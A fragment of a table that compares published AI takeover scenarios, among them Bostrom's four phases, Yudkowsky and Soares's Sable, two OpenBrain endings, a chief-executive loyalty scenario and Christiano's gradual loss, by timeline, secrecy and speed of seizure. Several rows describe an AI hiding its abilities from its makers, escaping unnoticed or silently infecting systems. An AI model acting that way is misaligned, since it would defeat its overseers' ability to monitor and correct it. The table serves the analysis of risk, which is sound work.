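| Bostrom's four phases | Not fixed; possibly minutes to days | The AI hides its abilities and plans from its makers | None | Not stated; perhaps minutes to days | Skill at AI research quickly brings every other ability |
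| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | A dangerous jump overnight; superintelligence much later | The AI escapes unnoticed | None that people understand | Probably months or more after the virus appears | The first AI able to escape also hides well |
| OpenBrain, race ending | Less than a year | The public is months behind until a leak | More than two years after the leak | Hours, after silent infection | People go on trusting the AI after the leak |
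| OpenBrain, slowdown ending | About a year | The same until the leak | Enough to change course | No seizure by force | Researchers solve the control problem in a few months |
| Kastner's chief executive | Less than a year | One man and his AI know | None before the AIs become loyal to him | No open move; a few weeks of secret retraining | Developers can set an AI's goals, but nobody can check them |
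| Christiano's gradual loss | Years | Little; the systems are in public use | Years, with no clear moment to act | Years, perhaps with a fast breakdown at the end | Competition stops people from giving up AI they don't understand |
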